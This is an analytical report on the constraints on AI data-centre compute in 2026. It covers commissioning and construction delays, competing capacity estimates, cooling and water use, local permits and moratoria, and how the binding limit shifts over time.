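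Commissioning can delay a large amount of capacity after the builders have finished. In November, Core Scientific, which builds and leases data centres, was billing its customer CoreWeave for 485 MW while another 100 MW was still in commissioning (Benzinga, *Core Scientific Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). A company whose building is late can rarely rent another, because vacancy in the main American markets fell to 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026 (Vincent, *CBRE*, 2026).

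### Prefabrication and imports

Developers can move some of the work into a factory, where workers assemble and test modules that contain much of the electrical and cooling equipment. The crew on site then connects them. In July, Energy Vault began building a campus in Snyder, Texas, for modular data centres designed by the developer Crusoe (Energy Vault, 2026). xAI saved time on its first Memphis site by converting a warehouse.

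Knuhtsen and colleagues expect modules to ease shortages of both labour and equipment. The case is stronger for labour, because a factory can keep one crew working on successive modules, whereas a crew on a remote site has to travel there and leave when the work ends. But a module needs the same breakers and transformers as an ordinary building, so it saves time on equipment only if its manufacturer has secured those parts early.

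Chinese manufacturers are another source of supply. Knuhtsen and colleagues think xAI probably uses transformers or breakers from the Chinese company Sieyuan, and they report that several American firms now act as brokers for such equipment. Sims (2026) explains in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* that the United States has imposed steep tariffs on Chinese goods, but its own factories still can't meet demand. A 50 percent tariff would cost a developer about as much as the surcharge in the earlier example, so it would do little to stop construction. A ban on Chinese equipment, however, would directly reduce supply.

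### How much capacity opened in 2026?

The best-known figures on delays come from Sightline Climate, a market-research company that renamed itself Currence in June. The company uses AI software to update its project database, and its analysts add context (Wang 2026, *Data center outlook*). The database covers 777 data-centre projects of more than 50 MW, announced worldwide since 2024, with a combined capacity of 190 GW.

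In February, Sightline Climate (2026) listed at least 16 GW of data-centre capacity due to open in 2026, across about 140 projects. Only about 5 GW was under construction, and the other 11 GW had no visible building work. In 2025, 26 percent of expected capacity had slipped. Sightline predicted from this that 30 to 50 percent of the 2026 capacity would be late.

The underlying data suggest more delays than predicted. If a data centre takes at least 12 months to build, all 11 GW that had not started construction by February, 69 percent of the total, should not be finished within the year. Sightline said projects could still catch up if work accelerated dramatically, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Sightline may also have undercounted the capacity under construction.

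The 16 GW is a world total, as Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) shows. In April, Bloomberg used Sightline's data to arrive at about 12 GW for the United States alone. Some later articles, including Sims's, gave the 16 GW as an American figure. In June, the investment bank Jefferies produced a different 12 GW figure, estimating that developers were building that much of the 24 GW planned in the United States for 2026, according to WireByte's *US Datacenter Capacity Delays Raise Concerns* (2026).

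| Capacity | What it measures for 2026 |
|---|---|
| 16 GW | Due to open worldwide (Sightline, February) |
| 12 GW | Due to open in the US (Sightline data, April) |
| 24 GW | Planned in the US (Jefferies, June) |
| 12 GW | Under construction in the US (Jefferies, June) |
| 21 GW | Forecast to open in the US (SemiAnalysis) |
| 14–16 GW | Forecast to open in the US (SynMax, July) |

Knuhtsen and colleagues, who work for SemiAnalysis, argue that Sightline tracks mainly large, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to be delayed. By their count, the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. SemiAnalysis sells a competing database, but other evidence supports their argument. BloombergNEF's *AI data center build advances at full speed* (2026) counted over 23 GW under construction worldwide in September 2025, with about three-quarters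 of it, or 17 GW, in the United States. Some of the US capacity was due after 2026, but at normal building speeds much of it should have opened in 2026.

SemiAnalysis also defends its forecast by noting that it has barely changed in six months, but a stable forecast can still be too high. SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* (2026) uses satellite images to argue that this one is. By July, developers had not cleared land for about 2 GW of the 21 GW, and several more gigawatts would have had to be finished faster than the typical project.

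Completions can be estimated from Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026). In November it put American capacity under construction at 58 GW, about double the level of a year earlier, and counted 38 GW of new starts over the previous 12 months. Capacity under construction therefore grew by about 29 GW, and

completions = starts − growth in capacity under construction = 38 − 29 = 9 GW.

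This estimate is rough. It falls to 5 GW if the earlier level was 25 GW instead of 29, and rises to 13 GW if that level was 33. It would also leave out sections that opened in buildings still under construction. Even so, it fits SynMax's forecast better than 21 GW does.

The largest AI site, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 MW of IT power running in November, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). xAI's Colossus 2 had about 946 MW and the Stargate campus in Abilene about 824 MW. Sites like these grow in steps. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) recorded an increase at Meta's Aiken site from 69 to 129 MW on 5 November, which raised its compute from 78,000 to 147,000 H100-equivalents.

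SynMax finds that projects usually stay on schedule once they have cleared land, and concludes that the bottleneck lies before construction. That is evidence against a severe shortage of crews or equipment on site. It is weaker evidence against a transformer shortage, because a developer who can't get a transformer may put off clearing land, and a satellite would show only an empty field.

The data firm IIR Energy expects about 37 GW of data centres to open in the United States in 2027, but developers of about 20 GW of that had not begun clearing land by 4 August 2026, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* (2026). The median project takes 18 months from clearing to completion, so a typical site that started clearing that day would open in February 2028. SynMax expects completions in 2027 to reach only the low 20s of gigawatts.

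## Cooling: heat, water and rack density

Since nearly all of a server's electricity becomes heat, cooling has to keep pace with the power supply. If a hall takes in 50 MW of IT power and can remove only 45 MW of heat, the other 5 MW warms the chips until they slow down or shut off. The heat that a stream of air or liquid carries away is

heat removed = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise,

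where specific heat is the energy that warms one kilogram of the fluid by one degree.

Cooling affects effective compute in two ways. Fans, pumps and chillers use electricity that chips could have used, and PUE accounts for most of this electricity use. Cooling equipment, however efficient, can also remove only a limited amount of heat from a whole hall and from any one rack, and that limit may be too low for the chips installed.

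### The power that cooling uses

A 100 MW facility has 66.7 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.5 and 90.9 MW at a PUE of 1.1. At 1.06 kW per H100, that is enough for 62,900 and 85,800 GPUs respectively, and cooling accounts for most of the difference.

*Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average PUE of 1.52, which gives a small server hall the same weight as a giant campus. Weighting by capacity lowers the average to 1.36 because the largest sites tend to be newer and more efficient, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026).

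*AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) simulated liquid cooling in 57 cities and found that the best current systems could reach a PUE of 1.07 to 1.08. The 1.31 kW per H100 in the earlier site example implies a peak PUE of about 1.17. Lowering it to 1.08 would let the site's 100 MW grid connection run about 83,000 GPUs instead of 76,300. The number of GPUs allowed by the electricity, materials and permit limits would rise in the same proportion, since each limit restricts the facility's total load.

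PUE doesn't reflect the large saving from removing server fans, because their electricity counts as IT use. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026) simulated a 2.1 MW hall and found that warm-water cooling cut its PUE from 1.43 to 1.25 and its total electricity use by 37.9 percent. The change in PUE explains a cut of only 13 percent. The IT equipment must therefore have used about 29 percent less electricity, presumably because it no longer needed fans.

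Measured savings are smaller. In *Cooling Matters* (2025), a liquid-cooled H100 node drew 6.99 kW at full load, 14 percent less than the 8.16 kW drawn by an air-cooled one. The liquid-cooled GPUs also ran about 17 percent faster because they stayed cooler. The lower power and higher speed together gave 37 percent more computing per kilowatt in a synthetic stress test, but real jobs may gain less.

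### Getting heat out of the rack

Air carries little heat for its volume. Removing 1 kW takes about 158 cubic feet of air a minute if the air warms by 11°C, according to TechTarget's *Scaling AI data center cooling for high-density servers*. At that temperature rise, a 142 kW GB300 rack would need about 10,600 litres of air a second, or 3 litres of water a second. Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so pushing enough air for that rack through a space designed for 40 kW would take about 45 times as much power.

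| Method | How it works | Practical rack density |
|---|---|---|
| Room air | Fans blow chilled air through the servers | Up to 20–40 kW |
| Rear-door heat exchanger | A radiator on the back of the rack cools the exhaust air | Higher than room air alone |
| Cold plates | Liquid flows through metal plates on the chips | At least 190–230 kW |
| Immersion | Servers sit in a fluid that doesn't conduct electricity | Above 100 kW |

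The range for air cooling reflects a disagreement between sources. Cruzes puts the limit at 20 to 30 kW, while TechTarget and TechRadar's *Powering the AI revolution* put it at 30 to 40 kW.

Cold plates have become the standard for AI. They usually leave some heat for the room air to remove (Ko and colleagues assume 20 percent), so most liquid-cooled halls also need air cooling. Nvidia's new Rubin generation has no fans, as Parker (2026) explains in *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* on the company's blog.

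Immersion can be even more efficient. In its two-phase form, the fluid boils on the chip and condenses above it. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) gives a PUE close to 1.01 for this form. But immersion needs purpose-built hardware and is hard to fit into an existing hall. The two-phase version also faces regulation of PFAS, a family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals.

Outside the building, one of three kinds of equipment releases the heat. A dry cooler is a large radiator with fans. A cooling tower evaporates water, which absorbs heat as it turns to vapour. A chiller is a refrigerator, which can make the coolant colder than the outdoor air but uses much more electricity.

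### Why an old hall can't take new racks

| Rack | Power |
|---|---|
| Most common in surveyed data centres | 4–5 kW |
| Nvidia Blackwell (first version) | About 120 kW |
| Nvidia GB300 | Up to 142 kW |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | 190–230 kW |
| Nvidia Kyber, announced for late 2027 | Up to 600 kW |

The Rubin figures are for two power settings listed in Hashrate Index's *nvidia vera rubin nvl72 specs breakdown*. Nvidia says the rack is in full production. The Kyber figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure*. It dates from the 2025 announcement, and the finished product may differ.

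Suppose an old hall has 500 empty rack positions, each with 10 kW of power and air cooling. Its spare 5 MW could power 35 GB300 racks, or 2,520 GPUs, at about 140 kW per rack. But each position can remove only 10 kW of heat, and even the best air cooling could remove only about 40 kW. The hall's cooling limit for GB300 racks is therefore zero, and they can't use its spare power until someone installs liquid cooling.

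The owner could still use the space for older chips. An air-cooled node of eight H100s draws at most 8.5 kW, so the 500 positions could hold 4,000 H100s, with one node in each. Spreading the hardware out this way won't work for Rubin. Nvidia also sells Rubin in a small eight-GPU server that draws about 24 kW, which a well-designed air-cooled rack could handle, but that server requires liquid cooling too, according to 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*.

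In a survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 76 percent of data centres had no rack of 30 kW or more. The survey counts buildings instead of megawatts and includes many that will never run AI, so it doesn't show that three-quarters of AI capacity lacks suitable cooling.

### What happens when cooling falls short

A chip's temperature depends on its coolant and on its own power. Ko and colleagues use the approximation

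chip temperature = coolant temperature + heat from the chip × thermal resistance,

where thermal resistance is the number of degrees the chip warms for each watt it gives off. When the chip gets too hot, it lowers its voltage and clock speed to produce less heat, which engineers call thermal throttling. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) puts the threshold at about 85°C for Nvidia's older V100, and TechRadar gives 90 to 100°C for current clusters.

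Suppose a 1,200-watt chip throttles at 85°C and has a thermal resistance of 0.03°C per watt. With coolant at 45°C, it runs at 45 + 1,200 × 0.03 = 81°C. If the outdoor equipment can't keep up and the coolant reaches 55°C, the chip can give off only (85 − 55) / 0.03 = 1,000 watts, a cut of 17 percent. Computing would fall by less, since Meta's planners found that performance drops more slowly than power in this range. A small cooling shortage is therefore less damaging than a missing transformer, which can leave whole rows of racks without power.

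When cooling is uneven, a few hot racks can slow thousands of cooler ones in a large training job. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) found that differences in airflow and power delivery left some GPUs hotter than others, and that the resulting throttling made training less efficient.

### Using water to save electricity

Evaporating a litre of water absorbs roughly two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a site that removed all its heat this way would use about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. The industry measures water use by water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres used on site per kilowatt-hour of IT electricity. Zhang and colleagues calculate WUE values from 0.38 to 2.63 for liquid cooling with evaporation, depending on climate and coolant temperature, with a median of 1.21. Nvidia's figure for conventional cooling towers, 2.6 million gallons per megawatt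 per year, is equivalent to a WUE of about 1.1.

In return, the site needs less power for cooling on hot days. *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (2026) cites a company in Central Europe that uses evaporation to lower its peak PUE from 1.35 to 1.10. At a 100 MW facility, that would raise the power available for IT in the hottest hour from 74.1 to 90.9 MW, enough for another 15,900 H100s. The paper therefore describes water as "a form of power capacity".

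The site can get this benefit by evaporating water only in hot weather. Zhang and colleagues found that running the sprays only when the outdoor temperature is above 30°C, instead of above 1°C, cuts median water use by 98 percent. But the water supply still has to meet demand on the hottest day. A storage tank can help meet that peak. At 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, eight hours of cooling for 90.9 MW would take about 1.1 million litres.

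Companies often describe newer sites as "closed-loop", which means that the same coolant recirculates through the servers, but a closed loop doesn't always save water. Microsoft's version uses dry coolers outdoors, so it needs almost no new water once it is full. Other closed loops pass through a cooling tower that sprays water over the outside of the pipes, and the spray evaporates.

### Hot climates and warm coolant

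A dry cooler can't make coolant colder than the outdoor air. Ko and colleagues found that in Tampa, Florida, it can't keep water at 32°C in summer. But it needs very little electricity to keep water at 45°C, the highest temperature that Rubin accepts. Over several days in midsummer, the fans of their simulated dry cooler drew at most 17 kW, while a chiller and cooling tower supplying water at 12°C drew up to 386 kW for the same servers.

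Zhang and colleagues found that coolant has to be at 33°C with evaporation, or 49°C with dry coolers, for sites in every climate zone to do without chillers for 99.5 percent of the year. At 45°C, dry coolers alone meet that standard on 77 percent of the world's land.

The remaining 0.5 percent is the hottest 44 hours or so of the year. A site that must run at full speed during those hours needs chillers and enough grid capacity to power them, even if the chillers sit idle the rest of the year. A company that accepts 99 percent uptime, as Meta does at many sites, could in principle leave out the chillers and slow its chips on the hottest afternoons.

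Warmer coolant makes chips run hotter, so they leak more current and draw more power for the same work. Zhang and colleagues found that the combined energy use of servers and cooling in their evaporative system was lowest with coolant at 21°C in San Francisco and 31°C in Hong Kong. Above those temperatures, the site uses more electricity even though PUE keeps improving, because the extra chip power counts as IT power. Nvidia says Rubin runs at full performance with 45°C coolant, but Zhang and colleagues note that it's unclear whether its power use stays constant.

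### Single sites or whole regions?

Cooling has most clearly held back compute at the level of one hall, one site or one company. *Why AI Chips Need Plumbing* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Meta wrote off about $1.3 billion of data-centre work in late 2022 so that it could redesign its buildings for the heat of AI chips. The slow fit-out of the Nebius campus in New Jersey involved both cooling and electrical work, while some Amazon sites lacked only electricity for their racks.

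The regional evidence is about water and is weaker. Zhang and colleagues cite reports that Google's data centres used 29 percent of the water consumed in The Dalles, Oregon, in 2021, and that a cluster in Iowa used 6 percent of its district's supply in one month while OpenAI was training GPT-4. They also cite a warning about water supplies in Phoenix and Tucson. These figures show pressure on local water, but none shows that it kept chips from running, though such cases could exist without being public. Seven of the twenty largest operators don't publish their water usage effectiveness (WUE), according to *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a study that Amazon's cloud business funded.

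There are also physical reasons to expect cooling to limit compute at particular sites rather than everywhere at once. Outdoor air is available everywhere, and a developer can add dry coolers without waiting for a shared network to expand. Chips are also far from the limits of liquid cooling. Ko and colleagues put the heat from AI chips at up to 106 watts per square centimetre, and Zhang and colleagues describe a laboratory design that removes 3,000 W/cm². The planetary heat limit in Epoch AI's GATE model is even further away.

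A hot region can run less compute than a cool one with the same power supply because cooling uses more of the power. Its chillers work hardest on summer afternoons, when air conditioning in homes and offices also strains many grids. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) estimates that cooling can take 10 to 20 percent of a data centre's power. A regional forecast can account for most of the effect of heat by using a higher peak PUE, which raises the power needed for each GPU. A separate cooling limit is more useful for a particular building, where the age of the hall and the type of rack can matter more than the climate.

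## Permits and local consent

A data centre can have chips, power and cooling ready and still be unable to run because a public body has not approved it. Elected councils and county boards make many of these decisions, so neighbours who oppose a project can affect how much compute runs.

### Gates, caps and delays

A gate is a yes-or-no decision, such as a vote on rezoning. A cap sets a maximum. At any moment, the permit limit is

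C_permits = g₁ × g₂ × … × min(cap₁, cap₂, …),

where each g is 1 if the developer has that approval and 0 if not, and each cap is in H100-equivalents. In the earlier worked example, the permit allowed 84,000 H100s and the grid connection 76,300. If the county refused to rezone the land, one g would be 0 and the site could run nothing, even with every other approval in hand.

In November, voters in the city of Oregon, Ohio, capped data centres at 25 MW, according to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*. A data centre at that limit could run about 19,100 H100s.

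An emissions cap limits how much energy a site can generate in a year, rather than its power at a given moment. Suppose an off-grid site's air permit allows 90 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year, and its turbines emit 0.1 kg per megawatt-hour. The turbines can generate 900,000 MWh a year, an average of 103 MW, which is enough for about 78,400 H100s. Turbines that emit half as much per megawatt-hour could support twice as many H100s under the same permit.

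A permit delay postpones a site's opening only if it pushes the building's completion past the date when power is available. The developer in the earlier timetable had its permit in month 12, its building in month 24 and its grid connection in month 60. If builders can't start without the permit, a one-year moratorium moves the building to month 36, but the site still opens in month 60. If on-site engines could have powered the site from month 24, the same moratorium would delay the opening by a year, and a forecast would have to move all of the site's GPUs to the following year.

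### What a large American site may need

| Permission | Who decides | Typical or legal time |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City or county | Months, or no hearing where zoning already allows data centres |
| Air permit | State or local air agency, under federal law | Up to a year after a complete application for a major source; often less for a smaller one |
| Water | Local utility for supply, state agency for withdrawals and discharges, Army Corps of Engineers for wetlands | 45 days for minor wetland work; supply and withdrawals vary by state |
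| Environmental review | Federal agency if the project needs a federal permit, land or money; some states have their own reviews | One year for a short federal review, two for a full one |
| Utility service | State utility commission | Varies by state, usually months |

The legal deadlines can understate the wait, because an agency may ask for more information before it accepts an application as complete.

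Zoning matters most where a developer needs an exception or a change of use. Data centres need no council approval in eight of Charlotte's zoning districts, according to TechRadar's *US counties are desperately trying to stop data centers from taking over* (2026).

An air permit covers turbines and backup engines. Under the Clean Air Act, a new plant is usually a major source if it could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant, with lower thresholds where the air is already polluted. A developer can stay below the threshold by accepting a limit on operating hours. But if a permit allows backup engines to run for 100 hours a year and the grid operator cuts the site's supply for 200, the engines can cover only half of that time.

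Utility commissions approve how a utility will serve a large customer and who will pay. In October, Indiana's commission approved a $737.3 million plan to supply a 390 MW Google project in Monrovia, according to Indiana Public Media's *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers* (2026). On-site power plants may need approval from a different body. Voters in Ashville, Ohio, rejected a deal with the developer EdgeConneX by about 82 percent, but a state siting board will decide on the company's 800 MW gas plant.

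### Moratoria in late 2026

Indiana Public Media reports that at least 50 Indiana counties had restrictions on data centres in October, up from about 30 in July. Of these, 32 had moratoria (temporary legal pauses, usually on new applications), 14 had regulatory ordinances and four did not permit data centres at all.

National totals depend on which local measures they include. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) uses a list of nearly 700 local measures, 84 percent of them enacted, but the list includes zoning updates as well as bans. Most local moratoria are pauses while officials write standards, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

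Some local governments adopted these pauses before they had a project to stop. Boise adopted one on 10 November although it had no applications for very large data centres (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Independence County, Arkansas, cited its water supply when it paused development through 2031 without a specific proposal (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*). Acting early makes legal sense because a developer who has not yet applied has a weaker claim that the rules changed halfway through.

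New York has gone further than most states. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul paused discretionary state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 MW or more. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), the pause lasts until the state finishes an environmental study, for which the order sets no deadline. It doesn't cover smaller sites, local permits or applications that were complete by 14 July. But the legislature has passed a bill with a 20 MW threshold, which Hochul had not signed when Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) appeared in August.

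The November elections made more pauses likely. Voters favoured new limits in 40 of 41 local measures on 3 November, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Cleanview counts nine states where the governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause, including Georgia and Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott's grid and permit restrictions were already in place. *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (Data Center Watch, 2026) counts 12 elected governors who support a ban or moratorium, which is a broader criterion than promising one. Governors also need legal authority to carry out a campaign pledge.

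### Lawsuits

A permanent ban on data centers would almost certainly fail in court because it excludes a lawful use of land, according to Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026). Moratoria are more likely to survive a legal challenge, but there is little case law on them, and the outcome depends on the state.

Some local governments may lack the power to impose a data center moratorium. Hill County, Texas, adopted a one-year moratorium in May, and a company with rights to buy 800 acres sued for $100 million. The company argued that Texas counties have only the powers the state gives them and that the pause had taken its property without compensation (National Law Review, *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause*). The county repealed the moratorium after two weeks, and the company dropped its suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees (Mondaq, 2026, *Using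 Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*). In Illinois, Logan County's state's attorney declared the county's 12-month moratorium invalid, which let a $5 billion project return to the approval process (Olsen, 2026, *Data center moratorium declared invalid*).

ECO TIP West says it spent more than $11 million on a 750 MW project in Chatham County, North Carolina, after the county confirmed that zoning allowed it. The company argues that this gave it a vested right to finish the project under the old rules. In Imperial County, California, a developer argues that the county used an emergency ordinance without showing an immediate threat to public health or safety. In July the judge pressed the county to identify the harm. Mondaq reports both cases. Neither outcome would settle the law in other states.

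### How much compute has opposition stopped?

| Source and period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, 2025 | Projects blocked or delayed amid local opposition | $152 billion or $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch, first quarter of 2026 | The same | At least 75 projects, about $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, second quarter of 2026 | The same | 45 projects, $68 billion |
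| SemiAnalysis, autumn 2026 | Capacity that moratoria are likely to delay | 3 projects, 2.3 GW |
| Cleanview, November 2026 | Planned capacity in states with a pause promised or imposed | 158.6 GW |

Data Center Watch's public summaries, *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* and *Q1 2026* (2026), combine blocked projects with delayed ones, although a cancelled campus and one that opens three months late affect compute very differently. Dollar values are also hard to convert into megawatts because some project budgets include chips and others don't. The second-quarter total comes from Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

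Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* (2025) found that 20 of the 30 protested projects it tracked in that quarter, or 66 percent, were blocked or delayed. This rate doesn't apply to data centres in general, because the sample included only projects that already faced opposition.

Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) describes how SemiAnalysis checked moratoria against individual projects. A moratorium changes a delivery date only if it covers the parcel and the planned use, is in force when the developer needs approval, and lasts longer than any other delay at the site. About 21 GW of projects are in areas with moratoria, but only 2.3 GW met all these conditions, including 0.8 GW in New York. The 2.3 GW is 6 percent of the 38 GW that SemiAnalysis expects to open in the United States in 2027.

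The audit is good evidence that moratoria have had little effect on projects due in 2027, since most of those already had permits. It is much weaker evidence about later years. It also leaves out Abbott's pause on state environmental permits. Many 2027 projects hadn't begun clearing land by August, and these may still need approvals.

Cleanview's figure of 158.6 GW, by contrast, overstates the effect of a pause. It is 41 percent of planned American capacity, but developers will never build much of it, even without a pause. A pause would have less effect on the 56.7 GW already under construction nationwide. A typical project takes 18 months from land clearing to completion, so a pause that begins in early 2027 would mainly reduce openings from the second half of 2028.

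### What residents object to, and how developers reply

Residents worry most consistently about paying for a data centre's power. Utilities often recover the cost of new lines and plants from all their customers, though companies increasingly offer to cover it themselves. Google says it will cover all the costs of the Monrovia plan, but critics fear that other customers will pay for $74 million of transmission upgrades. Entergy, which will supply 7 GW to Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, says Meta's payments will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years. Entergy profits from the deal, so its estimate needs independent checking. Even a developer that pays for all the new lines it needs can raise regional electricity prices by adding demand when supply is tight.

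Tom's Hardware reports that one project used 29 million gallons of water over 15 months before low pressure alerted its neighbours. OpenAI's Sam Altman says 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one almond, and Microsoft says its new design uses as little as a restaurant. Microsoft's comparison is more useful to a town, which needs to know how much water one site will take from its supply on the hottest day and can't work that out from an average per query.

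Noise comes from fans, chillers and engines that may run day and night. Developers can reduce it with barriers, quieter equipment and more distance from homes, and a town can set a decibel limit at the property line.

Complaints about air quality are harder to resolve because they conflict with complaints about bills. On-site gas plants reduce demand on the grid but release exhaust near homes. Regulators have authorised a 35-turbine Amazon plant to emit 33 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Those gases affect the climate everywhere, while nitrogen oxides and fine particles mostly affect people nearby.

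Supporters also point to tax revenue, jobs and national competitiveness. In La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a policy coalition, compares the buildout to railways and highways. Critics doubt that many permanent jobs will go to local people. Both can be right, because the country may gain from a site even if the site's neighbours lose. A binding community benefit agreement is one way to share the gain.

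### Project Jupiter and xAI's turbines

Project Jupiter, Oracle's campus for OpenAI in New Mexico, depends on several permissions. Its planned 2,450 MW of fuel cells could support a load of 1,440 to 1,880 MW after applying the IEA's margin for spares, enough for 1.1 to 1.4 million H100s.

The fuel cells need gas, but state regulators blocked the pipeline that was due to deliver it from August 2026. Oracle then issued a force majeure notice to protect itself financially against delay or cancellation, according to The Week's *Data centers: A physical drag on the AI boom* (2026).

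The plant's air permit was also still pending in November. Voters had just elected Deb Haaland as governor, and she had pledged to sign an executive order on her first day pausing new building until the state adopted "robust protections". The pause might not stop the campus, since most of it was already under construction, but a delay to the air permit could. If gas arrived in May 2027 and the permit in September, the fuel cells could not run until September.

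xAI took a different route in Memphis. It ran gas turbines at its first site for about a year, on the argument that temporary units needed no permit. In July 2025 the county health department permitted 15 turbines with a capacity of 247 MW, well below the 422 MW that the company had installed. At Colossus 2, Tom's Hardware reports, 59 unpermitted turbines released thousands of tons of pollutants into predominantly Black communities in Mississippi.

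These turbines powered real computing, so setting the permit limit at zero would have underestimated what xAI could run. A forecaster therefore has to judge both what a rule requires and whether officials will enforce it. Memphis has since become stricter. Its council split 6–6 on an 18-month moratorium, then approved a 135-day one by 7–5 on 20 October.

### Federal help and a foreign comparison

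In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for large data centres, including those that add more than 100 MW of load, and for the power equipment that serves them. He also asked them to exempt suitable projects from detailed environmental review and to make federal land available. A law passed the same month lets developers pay a fee to halve the deadlines for federal reviews, to six months for a short review and a year for a full one.

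These measures do little about local opposition. A campus on private land may need no federal environmental review, and a faster federal decision doesn't change a county's vote on zoning. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced bills for a national moratorium, but only 16 percent of the congressional winners that Data Center Watch analysed support a ban or moratorium at any level of government.

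In the United Arab Emirates, hereditary rulers can approve a campus without a local vote. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data centre there takes about 22 months from project approval to running chips, compared with 24 in the United States. The two-month gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. But the comparison leaves out the time a developer spends seeking approval, which is when local opposition has most of its effect. The American average also reflects places such as Texas more than California. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also model ten countries and find that an extra year of delay would drop the United States to fifth as a place to build.

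### Counting a permit once

Permitting belongs in the minimum as a separate limit when it restricts the whole site, as a zoning refusal or a 25 MW cap does. An air permit for turbines restricts only one source of power. At an off-grid site it still limits the whole site, because the turbines are the only source. At a site with a grid connection, it is simpler to count only the permitted turbines when calculating the electricity and grid limits.

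In the earlier example, 20 MW of turbines raised the site from 76,300 to 84,000 GPUs. If the air permit is refused, the site goes back to 76,300. An analyst who also subtracted 20 MW from the site's separate 110 MW permit would count the refusal twice and get 68,700.

Permitting delays do not always add to equipment delays. If a developer has already ordered a transformer that will take 36 months to arrive, a 12-month moratorium can pass during the wait, and adding the two would overstate the delay by a year. The two delays do add up if the developer's lender refuses to pay for the transformer until the developer has the permit.

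Published delay rates often include delays caused by permits. Perhaps half of the data centres due in 2026 will be late, and Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, attributes the delays to both power shortages and local resistance. A forecaster who halves the planned capacity and then subtracts the projects held up by opposition has removed some projects twice. A safer method is to list the projects and give each one a single opening date, based on when it will meet its last requirement.

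## How the binding limit moves over time and between places

Suppose a country's chips allow 100 units of compute and its power allows 200. Chips are the binding limit, and half the power goes unused. If the chip limit grows by 45 percent a year and the power limit by 15 percent, the chip limit passes the power limit after about three years, and power is the binding limit from then on.

### When one limit overtakes another

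The two limits are equal when

100 × 1.45^t = 200 × 1.15^t,

where t is the number of years. Taking logarithms and solving for t gives the crossing time:

t = ln(200/100) / (ln 1.45 − ln 1.15) = 0.693 / 0.232 = 2.99 years.

| Year | Chips allow | Power allows | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 1 | 145 | 230 | 145 |
| 2 | 210 | 265 | 210 |
| 3 | 305 | 304 | 304 |
| 4 | 442 | 350 | 350 |
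| 5 | 641 | 402 | 402 |

Effective compute doubles in less than two years before the crossing and takes about five years to double after it, although neither input's growth has slowed. A forecaster who extended the trend of the first three years would expect 641 units in year 5, about 60 percent too many.

The crossing time depends on the initial slack and the difference between the growth rates. If power initially allowed 180 units instead of 200, the crossing would happen about five months sooner. If power grew by 25 percent a year instead of 15, it would happen after 4.7 years, and if power grew as fast as chips, it would never happen.

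With more than two limits, one can bind briefly between two others. Suppose cooling initially allows 130 units, and this limit grows by 30 percent a year. In that case, chips bind for the first 2.4 years, cooling for the next 1.1, and power after that.

### A calculator that compares growth rates

The calculator for Stanford's course MS&E 435 compares growth rates without using starting amounts. Its default rates are 45 percent a year for chip production, 35 percent for networking, 28 percent for memory bandwidth and 15 percent for energy. It uses the lowest rate as the growth rate of the whole supply, so the defaults give 15 percent, with energy as the bottleneck.

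In the example above, that method would predict 152 units after three years, half the true figure, because a slow-growing limit doesn't bind while it still has slack. The method gives the right growth rate only once the slowest-growing limit has become the lowest.

Some of the suggested experiments would not have the intended effect. Raising chip growth above 80 percent would not shift the bottleneck to energy, because energy is already the bottleneck at the default settings. Cutting demand growth from 310 to 100 percent a year would not let supply catch up, because supply grows only 15 percent a year and any existing shortage would get worse.

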